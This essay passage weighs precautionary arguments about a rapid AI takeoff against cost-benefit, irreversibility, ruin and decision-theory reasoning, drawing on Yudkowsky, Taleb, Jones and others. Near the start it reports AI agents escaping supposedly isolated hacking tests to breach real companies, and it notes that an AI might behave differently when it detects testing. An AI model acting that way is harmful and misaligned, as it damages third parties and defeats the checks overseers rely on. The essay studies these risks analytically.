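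Checks on whether a test is sealed off from the outside world have also failed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI recognised that its agents were probably responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Both companies had believed that their tests were isolated, and later paused some of their work.

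These incidents were failed checks, like wrongly declaring a gun unloaded. Competent people were confident that a test could not reach anything real, and they were wrong. The incidents did not resemble a foom, since no agent redesigned itself into something more capable and people were able to intervene. Without a count of all the tests that stayed isolated, nobody can calculate an error rate like the one in 10,000 above.

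An AI system also differs from a gun in that it might behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Repeating the test would then add little assurance, because every repetition could give a false result for the same reason.

How often people "handle" AI depends on what counts as handling. People use existing models constantly, so even a rare failure will happen somewhere, and a standing rule makes sense for ordinary precautions such as keeping tests away from real networks. They train new, more capable systems much less often. If ten companies each did this twenty times a year, and wrongly judged a dangerous system safe once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one such mistake in a year would be about 2%. The case for caution about a rapid takeoff therefore has to rest much more on the size of the loss than it does with guns, where repetition makes an accident almost certain.

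The precautionary argument assumes permanence, because its premise 3 concerns a loss that nobody can reverse. Most AI failures can be reversed. A hospital can stop using a bad sepsis tool, and a company can shut down agents that escape a test. The gun rule is therefore most useful for systems that could plausibly do irreversible harm, and much less useful as a rule for every chatbot.

The rule makes sense for guns partly because it is easy to follow, and precautions with AI often aren't. Disconnecting a test from the internet costs little compared with training a frontier model, but not training the model at all could cost billions of dollars and delay whatever good it would have done. The rule doesn't help decide how much to give up for safety, because pointing a barrel at the ground requires almost no sacrifice.

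### Guns, landmines and bridges

The comparison between AI and a gun that may be loaded has no clear origin. Yudkowsky used the image of a gun in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), but to make a different point. He recalled realising in late 2002 what his 1997 AI proposals would have done if anyone had carried them out. He refused to console himself that the gun "wasn't really loaded" because he had never had any code to run. He had intended to build the gun, load it, put it to his head and pull the trigger, and even the cleverest arguments for each step would not have stopped the bullet.

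Cooper's rule is meant for someone who thinks a gun is probably empty, whereas Yudkowsky stipulates that the gun in his image is loaded. The image expresses a forecast that an AI built by people who do not know how to make it safe would be fatal, so a reader who doubts the forecast has no reason to be persuaded by the image.

The landmine example in the same essay fits uncertainty better. Yudkowsky wrote that there are many clever arguments for stepping on ground that might contain a mine, and that they sound less clever after the explosion. He concluded that only one policy could have saved him while he was ignorant: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." Some researchers he had met treated their ignorance as a reason to go ahead. They told him they did not know their plan couldn't work, and asked how he could be so sure they wouldn't win the lottery. He replied,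 in effect, that people who do not know the rules cannot work out the penalty for not knowing them.

That is a good answer to someone who thinks that not knowing whether something is dangerous makes it acceptable to proceed. But the landmine policy is much stricter than Cooper's. It requires proof of safety before the first step, as the strongest version of the precautionary principle does, whereas the gun rule lets people keep handling guns if they follow certain precautions. People accept the stricter policy in a former war zone because they know that somebody laid mines there. If they applied it to every unsurveyed field, they could hardly leave home.

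One reader of the essay expected the safety problem to take longer to solve than the first powerful AI would take to build, and objected that whoever insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. Another replied that there is no point in finishing sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Yudkowsky had anticipated the worry, and suspected that researchers found it easier to imagine a rival beating them than their own mistake killing everyone. He may have been right about their psychology, but a rival who takes no precautions is still a danger. The gun rule does not address this danger, because one person's caution at a shooting range does not make someone careless more likely to fire first.

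An earlier work, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), comes closer to the gun rule, though it does not mention guns. It discusses how to design an AI that helps people and does not harm them, and argues that "conservative" assumptions are different for a designer than for a forecaster. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue is being conservative if she assumes that half the expected number of drivers will come, while the engineer designing the bridge is being conservative if he assumes ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks.

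He applied this to AI in tables that put the two sorts of assumption side by side:

| Question | Conservative forecast | Conservative design assumption |
|---|---|---|
| How long is takeoff? | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
| Can people correct mistakes? | Someone can always pull the plug | The first version must have no unrecoverable errors |
| How powerful is the AI? | It needs human cooperation | It has its own advanced nanotechnology |

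A further table of design assumptions has the AI able to hide unfriendly thoughts if it tried, and the programmers making fundamental philosophical errors.

A designer could plan for a takeoff lasting hours while thinking it unlikely, just as an engineer can plan for fifteen-ton trucks without expecting them every day. Yudkowsky reasoned that a few million lives would depend on a traffic-control AI, while an AI with advanced nanotechnology could affect billions. By simple arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of the second should count as much as certainty of the first. He did not accept the arithmetic strictly, but he thought it showed that designers should consider how much is at stake in a scenario as well as how probable it is.

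He also recognised that designers can always make their assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible. He therefore recommended overdesign "especially when it costs very little", and added that it might take less effort than people expect. The gun rule also depends on the precaution taking little effort. He assumed a fast takeoff partly out of caution and partly because, as he wrote in the next section, he thought it the most likely outcome. A reader who rejects that forecast can still use the engineering argument.

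One weakness of that argument is that a precaution against a fast takeoff does not always help in a slow one. Extreme secrecy, for example, might keep a dangerous design out of the wrong hands if the takeoff lasted only weeks. Over ten years, secrecy would also stop outside researchers from finding the design's flaws.

The 2010 LessWrong post *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, by a user called Mass Driver, asks how people should prepare when they do not know whether a foom will happen. The gun comparison fits that question, though neither the post nor the discussion below it makes the comparison. The post proposes a "shield AI" of limited power that would find and destroy other AIs that were growing too powerful too quickly. When some commenters complained that such a ban was conservative, a defender cited the unprecedented risks and stubborn uncertainty, and was "happy to be a conservative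 on this issue". Another commenter thought it would matter little if no foom happened, because an AI smart enough to take over the world would be dangerous however it got there. A critic pointed out that the shield would need spying and enforcement networks across the whole world, which suggests that the rule about loaded guns would apply to the shield too.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Anyone can open a gun to check that it is empty, but no one can inspect an advanced AI's goals this way. A comment on Astral Codex Ten describes the resulting stand-off in the debate about foom: one side presumes that people can contain an AGI until someone proves otherwise, the other presumes that they cannot, and each treats the same unresolvable uncertainty as support for its own default. Without a reliable inspection, mistakes are harder to catch, which is a reason for more caution. But caution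 also becomes more burdensome, because there is no clear point at which to stop taking precautions. Even Morrison's gun can be taken apart for cleaning, and he accepts that a gun lying on a table endangers nobody. The closest equivalent for AI is a model that no one is running, though a thief could copy it and run it elsewhere.

A more serious difference is that everybody knows loaded guns exist. People have counted the accidents, and Grammel reports that putting a finger on the trigger too early directly causes about 60% of inadvertent discharges. By contrast, nobody has observed a rapid AI takeoff. Wheatley (2024), in *People are wrong on the internet, AI edition*, compares giving everyone access to AI with a game of Russian roulette in which the players know neither how many chambers there are nor how many are loaded. The comparison is apt, but it assumes that at least one chamber is loaded,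 which is part of what sceptics dispute.

The gun rule cannot settle that dispute. It explains why someone who already takes a danger seriously should not relax after a reassuring check, but it gives no reason to take the danger seriously in the first place. People do not treat every umbrella as loaded, although nobody has ruled out that one might conceal a gun. They apply the rule to guns because they already know that guns fire bullets and that some guns people call empty are loaded. For AI, the corresponding knowledge has to come from the evidence about self-improvement, which shows that a rapid takeoff is possible but not that it is likely.

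The rule also lets people own guns and fire them. Cooper's fourth rule is about what to do before shooting, and would have no purpose if the first rule forbade shooting. A laboratory that followed the same approach would build advanced AI under strict precautions, arranged so that no single mistake could be catastrophic. Someone who wants to ban such systems needs a further argument, either that no precautions would be enough or that the possible loss is too great to risk.

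Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* likens proposals to restrict AI to gun control, and argues that both fail for much the same reasons. This is a weak argument about AI because it transfers a conclusion from one political dispute to another. But the article does identify a real difference between a habit that a careful person adopts for herself and a law that binds everyone. A shooter gives up nothing she values by following Cooper's rule, but a company forbidden to train a model may lose a great deal, and will want a stronger justification than a shooting instructor's slogan.

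### Warnings about earlier models

A common objection to caution is that people have heard the same warnings before. Astral Codex Ten readers discussed a version that measures AI systems by the number of calculations used to train them. The argument is that safety advocates worried about systems trained with 10²³ calculations and then 10²⁴, both of which turned out to be safe, and now they worry about 10²⁵. On this view they are oversensitive, like someone who keeps calling a gun loaded after it has clicked harmlessly many times.

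The blogger Scott Alexander replied with a medical example, in an essay also released as an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024). A patient wants to take an experimental drug, and his doctor warns that 100 mg may be unsafe. He takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns him against going higher, but he survives 250 mg and 500 mg. By now he thinks the doctor is a fraud, so he takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that if someone warns that something might happen now and it doesn't, the warning was not a failed prediction.

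The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace provided a formula that makes the patient's reasoning precise. Suppose that every trial has the same unknown probability p of disaster, and that all values of p from 0 to 1 seem equally plausible at the start. The chance of n safe trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Weighting each value of p by that chance gives the probability of disaster on the next trial, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

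∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

After 8 safe trials the estimate is 10%, and after 98 it is 1%. If the patient had safely taken 100 mg 98 times, he could reasonably have used that record to estimate the danger of another 100 mg.

He could not use the formula for 1,000 mg, because it assumes that p stays the same from one trial to the next, and each higher dose has its own probability of killing him. The assumption also fails when every trial uses a more capable AI system. The safety of earlier models is good evidence about models of similar ability, but not about a system that can do what no earlier system could.

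A commenter on Alexander's essay worked through a case in which the danger lies at an unknown point ahead. Someone is 99% sure that an event will happen within the next 1,000 days, and thinks each day equally likely. After 990 uneventful days, she should be only about 50% sure that it will happen at all. But the chance that it will happen the next day has risen from about 0.1% to about 5%, because the remaining 50% is spread over only ten days. Laplace's formula would give about 0.1% after 990 safe trials, which is fifty times too low for this case.

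If the days stand for steps in AI capability, a long run of harmless models can make it less likely that any model will be dangerous but more likely that the next one will be. The result depends heavily on how likely a person thought the danger was at the start. Someone who began with a 1% belief in the danger, spread over the same 1,000 steps, would still put the chance at the next step at about one in 100,000 after 990 harmless ones. A critic in the same discussion complained that Alexander's examples assume what is in dispute, since everyone already agrees that any drug is harmful at some dose. The complaint is fair, because Alexander's reply shows that a few safe models do not refute the warning but gives someone who never believed in a dangerous threshold no reason to change her mind.

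A long enough record without disaster would still weaken the warning. Alexander's discussion with his readers turned to Fidel Castro, whose death people had predicted for years before it happened. His being alive at 90 was no reason to doubt that he was mortal, but his being alive at 150 would have been. Life tables show when a person's survival becomes surprising, but there is no such table for AI. One commenter noted that it isn't obvious whether to measure the approach to danger by time, computing power or the amount of training data.

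Another reader asked which prediction about AI danger had proved false, and wanted a link or at least a name. The question matters because "a model like this could be dangerous" and "this model will cause a disaster" are different claims, and a harmless release is strong evidence only against the second. People who issue warnings could make their record easier to judge by stating in advance which capabilities would lead them to expect serious harm. If systems then repeatedly passed that point without causing harm, the warnings should lose credibility and the precautions based on them should be relaxed.

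## Why a catastrophe and a delay are not weighed equally

Unlike the gun rule, a short calculation can show how much safety is worth paying for, if people can put rough numbers on the danger. Suppose that a catastrophe would cause a loss L and has probability p, and that a precaution costing C would lower the probability to q. Without the precaution, the expected loss (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size) is pL. With it, people pay C for certain and still face an expected loss of qL. The precaution is worth taking if C + qL is less than pL, which rearranges to

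p − q > C/L

A precaution is justified only if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by more than C/L, where C is the loss from the delay and L is the loss from the catastrophe. Even a 50% probability of catastrophe does not justify a precaution that leaves it at 50%.

Suppose the loss from a catastrophe (L) is 1,000 times the loss from taking a precaution (C). The precaution is then worth taking only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. If it removes a tenth of that probability, the probability must start above 1%. At 2%, the reduction is 0.2 points, which is enough, but at 0.5% it is only 0.05 points. A measure with the same C that removed half of the probability would be worth taking at anything above 0.2%. C must include the benefits people lose by waiting as well as the money they spend.

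Some versions of the precautionary principle skip this calculation and tell people to assume the worst. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik objects with an example of two new pesticides, each tested in one preliminary study. Pesticide A looks very likely to cause cancer, and pesticide B shows no sign of it. Someone who assumes the worst about both must spend as much on controlling B as on controlling A. Tomasik would rather give A a probability of, say, 0.9 and B one of 0.4. He accepts that these figures are partly arbitrary but thinks assuming 1.0 for both is more arbitrary.

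Tomasik nevertheless recommends great caution about unprecedented technologies, such as molecular nanotechnology. If the technology works, people can use it for billions of years, so a delay loses them a tiny part of the benefit, whereas a mistake could be permanent. This is premise 4 in its simplest form. The argument is more persuasive for humanity as a whole than for people who would die during the delay. Tomasik also warns that careless developers may overtake careful ones who go too slowly.

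### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

Extinction is permanent, whereas people can end a delay whenever they like. Economists have shown that this difference matters even to someone indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to develop wild land when its value if preserved is still uncertain. Because developed land cannot be restored, preserving it has the extra benefit that the owner can learn more before deciding whether to develop it. Economists call this benefit "quasi-option value", and Claude Henry described the same effect that year.

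As an invented example, suppose a company could switch on a self-improving AI system that has a 5% chance of being unsafe. The system would bring a gain of 100 if it is safe and a permanent loss of 1,000 if it is not. Switching it on now has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, so a company that had to choose between now and never would go ahead.

Suppose that waiting a year would reduce the gain to 90, but that research during the year would show whether the system is safe. The company would switch on only a safe system, so waiting would be worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5. If the company learned nothing during the year, waiting would be worth only 35.5, less than going ahead at once. The quasi-option value is the difference between 85.5 and 35.5, or 50.

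If the research never wrongly flags a safe system, waiting is the better choice as long as the research catches more than 19% of unsafe ones. Even this low threshold may be hard to reach if the AI can tell when it is being tested.

Waiting has this extra value only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn, according to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on cost-benefit analysis. The OECD adds that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, for example when firms buy equipment that has only one use. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land.

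That assumption is false for many harms from AI, because people discover them only by using AI. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) shows that when regulators learn this way, adopting AI faster is generally better because it reveals harms sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can reverse it.

Gans has a good argument against delaying ordinary uses of AI, whose failures people can usually reverse. But his result gives little support to an experiment that might start a rapid takeoff, because people could no longer act on what they learned from the catastrophe. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model a society that learns about the risks over time, and find that it does best to adopt the technology gradually. They also find that if the damage is proportional to the gains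 in productivity, society should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly.

### Repeated gambles and ruin

The C/L test considers one decision at a time, but a series of gambles that each look reasonable can add up to a terrible one. If each gamble carries a 1% chance of destruction, the chance of surviving n of them is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 50% after 70 gambles and 13% after 200.

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) base a version of the precautionary principle on the danger of repeatedly risking ruin. They define ruin as a loss from which there is no recovery, like that of a gambler who has lost everything and cannot keep playing. They argue that if a small risk of ruin seems acceptable once, it will seem acceptable again, and that the chance of ruin approaches certainty as the exposures accumulate.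 They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

This conclusion holds only if the danger in each round stays high enough. If the chance of ruin starts at 1% and halves every round because people learn from each one, the chance of surviving forever is about 98%. The argument is strongest against developers who keep taking the same risk without getting better at controlling it. It also assumes a series of gambles. Good hoped for an ultraintelligent machine that stayed docile, and such a machine might prevent later gambles. Building it would then be a single large risk.

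Taleb and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on repetition. They measure harm as the total destruction over all the time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so they count its harm as infinite. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. In the C/L test, an infinite L makes C/L zero, so every precaution that lowers the danger at all would pass, however large C is.

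The blog post *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014) describes a hypothetical physics experiment that could provide cheap, clean fusion power but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a black hole that swallows the Earth. Its author would accept that risk. He also argues that permanent harm is not necessarily infinite harm, since some permanent harms are small.

A worse problem with treating the loss as infinite is that a 10% danger and a 1% danger then have the same expected loss, so a government could not say that reducing the danger from 10% to 1% had achieved anything. A very large but finite loss L avoids this and is enough for the precautionary argument. But people then have to weigh the size of the danger against what they would give up to reduce it, a comparison that Taleb and colleagues wanted to rule out in cases of ruin.

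They apply the principle only to harm that could spread through a whole system and never be reversed. This excludes crossing a road, because one pedestrian's death does not cause everyone else's, and the Loch Ness monster, which could do no harm beyond its lake. They also say that people can treat some risks as practically zero, such as ending life on Earth by scratching one's nose, since nature has survived trillions of small disturbances. This is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim about infinite harm, because any probability above zero, multiplied by infinite harm, is still infinite.

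By their criteria, a foom would count as possible ruin, unlike most failures of present AI systems. They also warn against countering a threat with a new intervention, which may bring systemic risks of its own, and prefer removing the cause. That would be an argument against the "shield AI" that Mass Driver proposed.

Taleb and colleagues' treatment of uncertainty bears directly on premise 2. They argue that more uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely in both directions, and that good luck at one extreme cannot compensate for ruin at the other. Doubts about a model are therefore a poor reason to dismiss the risks it predicts, though people often cite them as one. If outcomes follow a bell curve whose average is three standard deviations above the point of ruin, the chance of ruin is about 0.13%. If people become less sure and the standard deviation doubles, the chance rises to about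 6.7%, although the average is the same. The example assumes that the average outcome is safe and that doubt leaves it unchanged, but many people who expect AI to go well would accept both assumptions.

Critics of the 2014 paper mostly disputed its application of the principle to genetically modified crops, which it argued should be severely limited. *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* agrees that almost no risk of extinction should be tolerated but denies that these crops pose one, because ecosystems tend to settle into a new balance even after an invasive species does great damage. Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category* (2015) objects to treating all such crops as one category. "AI" is at least as broad a category, since it includes both a sepsis alarm and a system that redesigns itself.

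Taleb and colleagues thought biological expertise was largely irrelevant to judging the risk of ruin, just as a carpenter's expertise is irrelevant to the odds at roulette. A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog replied that someone who knows how a wheel is built may well know whether it is fair. The reader was right, and the same is true of AI. Ruin theory describes what follows if an activity can destroy everything, but computer scientists have to find out whether AI can.

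Gelman (2015) was broadly sympathetic to Taleb but wary of arguments about the burden of proof, which he thought resembled a bet with only one side. He accepted that correlated risks deserve separate treatment. Deaths in car crashes are nearly independent of one another, whereas an asteroid could kill everyone at once. The expected number of deaths is the same whether 1% of people die or there is a 1% chance that everyone dies, but in the first case the survivors can carry on.

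### Growth against extinction

So far L has been a given number. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to work out how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% but adds a 1% chance of human extinction. He calls the extinction figures he tries "completely made up" and uses them to show how the answer depends on the assumptions.

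Comparing consumption with survival requires a value for a year of life. American figures suggest about $250,000, or roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. A 1% chance of losing a year of life is therefore an expected loss of about 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain from using the AI, so people should use it. As they become richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and life becomes more valuable by comparison. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

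How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call the curvature of utility and measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. The results are very different:

| γ | Years of using the AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
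|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the loss is 12%, and people should not use the AI at all, whichever γ they choose.

Jones then considers a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or brings great wealth. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting. In the last column, AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

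| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the middle column, even infinite wealth justifies only a limited risk when γ is 2, because wellbeing then has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, an average American's wellbeing is 6, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. If people would otherwise stay at 6 forever, they should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. Jones's limit is half of that because ordinary growth would bring them closer to 7 without the gamble. When γ is 1 or below, there is no ceiling, and people should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and most economists who work with these functions use a γ above 1.

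Longer lives change the acceptable risk because an extra year of life does not lose its value as an extra dollar does. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, giving more weight to the distant future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not extend lives. If AI does extend them, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all the later generations would live longer too.

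These results make premise 4 less obvious. Someone who expects only wealth from AI should be very cautious unless her γ is close to 1, but someone who expects it to double lifespans could accept a one-in-four chance of disaster. The second conclusion assumes that the alternative is never having AI. If a delay would make the same AI safer, people could avoid much of the risk and still gain most of the extra years of life, and Jones accepts that waiting may then be best. He also notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, and that people who think extinction is worse would accept less risk.

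Jones (2025) later asked, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, how much to spend on making AI safer, assuming that companies will build it anyway. US agencies typically value one life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. This result does not depend on counting future generations. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

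In his baseline, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year. Across ten million simulations with varied assumptions, the average was 8.1%, although in a third of them the best amount was zero. In an article from Stanford GSB (2026), his business school, he says the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

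The baseline recommendation does not seem to pass the C/L test. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person, and on Jones's assumptions, spending all of it would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000. The first dollars spent would reduce the risk somewhat more per dollar, but the benefit would still be less than the cost. The discrepancy appears to arise because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but measures spending as a share of ten years' income. If the risk were 5%, the same proportional reduction would be worth $125,000 and would pass. Jones is right that the loss is enormous even if only living people count, but justifying large spending also requires either a higher risk than his baseline or a more effective way to reduce it.

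### How plausible a catastrophe must be

Almost any story can pass the C/L test if L is large enough. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom later wrote a version with the philosopher Blaise Pascal as the victim. In outline, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to repay you a thousandfold tomorrow. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a trillion, so you refuse. He then promises a quadrillion times the value of the wallet. The expected gain is now a thousand times what you would give up, and he can raise his offer more easily than you can raise your doubts. Something is wrong with the reasoning if he can always win by promising more.

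Pascal's wager is the argument that people should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. Denis Diderot objected that an imam could reason the same way. There might also be a god who punishes those who believe out of self-interest, and the wager gives no reason to prefer one god to another. This "many-gods" problem also arises with AI. One person can imagine that training the next model will doom humanity, and another that failing to train it will leave people defenceless against a later disaster. If neither has any evidence, they cannot use the size of the imagined losses to decide what to do.

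One remedy is to ignore very small probabilities. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed treating any probability below one in 10,000 as zero, because that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day, and such a man gives it no thought. A good reason for such a rule is that when someone arrives at a probability of one in a trillion, the chance that she made a mistake in her reasoning is far greater than that, so she learns little from the figure.

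But ignoring small probabilities can be dangerous, because small risks add up when people take them repeatedly. Whether a danger falls below a threshold also depends on how people divide it up. If AI could escape human control in a thousand ways, each with a one in 50,000 chance, someone who examined them separately would dismiss them all and miss a total risk of about 2%. And a government following Buffon would spend a great deal to remove a danger just above his threshold, but nothing to remove an equally terrible one just below it.

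In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) proposes a sliding scale instead of a cut-off, in which the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court accepts that some guilty people will go free to avoid convicting the innocent. In both, the burden of proof falls more heavily on the side whose mistakes do more harm. Price criticises a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. He argues that the editors could not have had the expertise to be as certain as that dismissal requires.

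Price also recalls the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after NASA officials disputed engineers' warnings that its seals would fail in the cold. NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk for AI that could destroy humanity.

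This limit is far below Buffon's. Airlines can check that they meet it because they make tens of millions of flights a year. Nobody could show that a first attempt at superintelligence met it, so requiring it before building such a system would amount to a ban. The limit is much easier to accept as a threshold for investigating the risk, because C then includes only some research and attention.

The evidence required to act on a possible catastrophe can be weak, but some must be required, or Pascal's mugger would qualify. Price recommends listening to people with relevant training or experience, and some leading AI researchers have given warnings. Taleb and colleagues ask whether harm could spread through a whole system. A plausible mechanism that has been partly measured is better evidence than expert warnings or the potential for harm to spread. The use of AI to speed up AI research is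 such a mechanism, although a mechanism for rapid progress does not show that people would lose control of it.

Thorstad, who disputed the case for a rapid takeoff, has also criticised the way some philosophers calculate L. They often count all the people who might live if humanity survives for millions of years, which makes L so large that the tiniest reduction in risk seems to outweigh everything else. His reply uses a simple model. Suppose each century of human life has value v, and extinction has the same probability r in every century. The expected value of the future is

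v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r

If people remove a fraction f of this century's risk but leave later centuries' risk unchanged, the expected value rises by fv, whatever r is. A higher r means more risk to remove but a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. For example, the future is worth four centuries on average if r is 20% and 999 centuries if r is 0.1%, but in both cases removing a tenth of this century's risk adds a tenth of a century.

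An astronomical L depends on the assumption that risk will fall to a very low level after the present danger and stay there. Some people expect a well-aimed superintelligence to make the future that safe, but this is a further, optimistic claim about AI. Thorstad's criticism weakens a calculation like Jones's much less, because it counts only people now alive. Defenders of precaution would do better to use the smaller L, since it is already very large.

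They can also reply that the problem of how to treat tiny probabilities doesn't arise for AI, because the estimated danger is far greater than the mugger's one in a trillion. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% in the 2022 tournament is about 38 times Buffon's threshold.

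The reply is good, but people who use it concede that the size of the loss is not enough by itself. They also rely on probabilities, including the extinction estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor consider too unreliable for policy. Those estimates cover all AI dangers, including those that do not require a foom, and they do not show how much any precaution would help. In the example where L is 1,000 times C and the precaution removes a tenth of the danger, the break-even point was 1%. The tournament's AI experts, whose median estimate was 3%, would take the precaution, and its superforecasters would not.

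## How to choose when there are no probabilities

The C/L test needs an estimate of how much a precaution would reduce the danger. Decision theorists have also devised rules that need no probabilities, only a list of what could happen under each option. Suppose a government must either let AI companies proceed at full speed or make them slow down, and that there will be either a foom with a badly aimed AI or no foom.

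| | Foom | No foom |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −100 | +10 |
| Go slow | −20 | +4 |

These payoffs are invented, and their units are arbitrary. In this example, going slow makes a foom much less harmful, perhaps because people have had time to prepare, but it means giving up 6 units of benefit if no foom comes.

### Four rules on one table

Maximin compares only the worst outcome of each option. The worst result of proceeding is −100 and the worst result of going slow is −20, so the government goes slow. People can use this rule by ranking the outcomes, without saying how much worse one is than another.

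The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between the outcome a government gets and the best one it could have had in the same circumstances. If there is a foom, a government that proceeded gets −100 when it could have had −20 by going slow, a regret of 80. If there is no foom, a government that went slow gets 4 when it could have had 10 by proceeding, a regret of 6. Under this rule, the government again goes slow.

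A third rule is to treat the two possibilities as equally likely. Proceeding then averages −45 and going slow averages −8. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this rule essentially arbitrary, because people who know nothing about the probabilities have no reason to think them equal. The answer also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. If they split "no foom" into "slow takeoff" and "no takeoff", the probability of a foom falls from a half to a third. If they split "no foom" into fourteen possibilities, it falls to one in fifteen, and proceeding becomes the better choice without any new evidence.

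The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism. A person gives a weight α to each option's best outcome and 1 − α to its worst:

Proceed: 10α − 100(1 − α) = 110α − 100
Go slow: 4α − 20(1 − α) = 24α − 20

Under Hurwicz's rule, proceeding is better only if α, the weight on the best outcome, is above 80/86, or about 0.93. An α of 0 is the same as maximin, and an α of 1 means considering only the best outcome. The rule does not specify which α to use.

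If the government knew the probability p of a foom, it could compare expected values, which are 10 − 110p for proceeding and 4 − 24p for going slow. Proceeding has the higher expected value only if p is below 6/86, or about 7%. This threshold and the 0.93 threshold for α add up to one because both options turn out best without a foom and worst with one, so α plays the same role in the calculation as the probability of no foom. A government that set α at 0.95 would act exactly as if it believed the chance of a foom was 5%, and would have to defend its choice of α in much the same way as it would defend that probability.

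Three of the four rules favour going slow, and so does Hurwicz's for anyone who is not extremely optimistic. But the payoffs produce that agreement, as some changes to them show:

| Change to the payoffs | Maximin | Minimax regret | Equal probabilities | Proceeding has the higher expected value if the chance of a foom is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Go slow | Go slow | Go slow | 7% |
| Proceeding into a foom pays −1,000 | Go slow | Go slow | Go slow | 0.6% |
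| Proceeding without a foom pays +100 | Go slow | Proceed | Proceed | 55% |
| Going slow into a foom pays −96 | Go slow | Proceed | Proceed | 60% |

The last two rows roughly match the views of critics of caution. Some expect enormous benefits from AI, and others think a slowdown would hardly help if a foom came. Anyone who holds either view as strongly as the table assumes will favour caution only if they use maximin or a high estimate of the danger. Even maximin could favour proceeding if the table had a third column in which going slow was disastrous.

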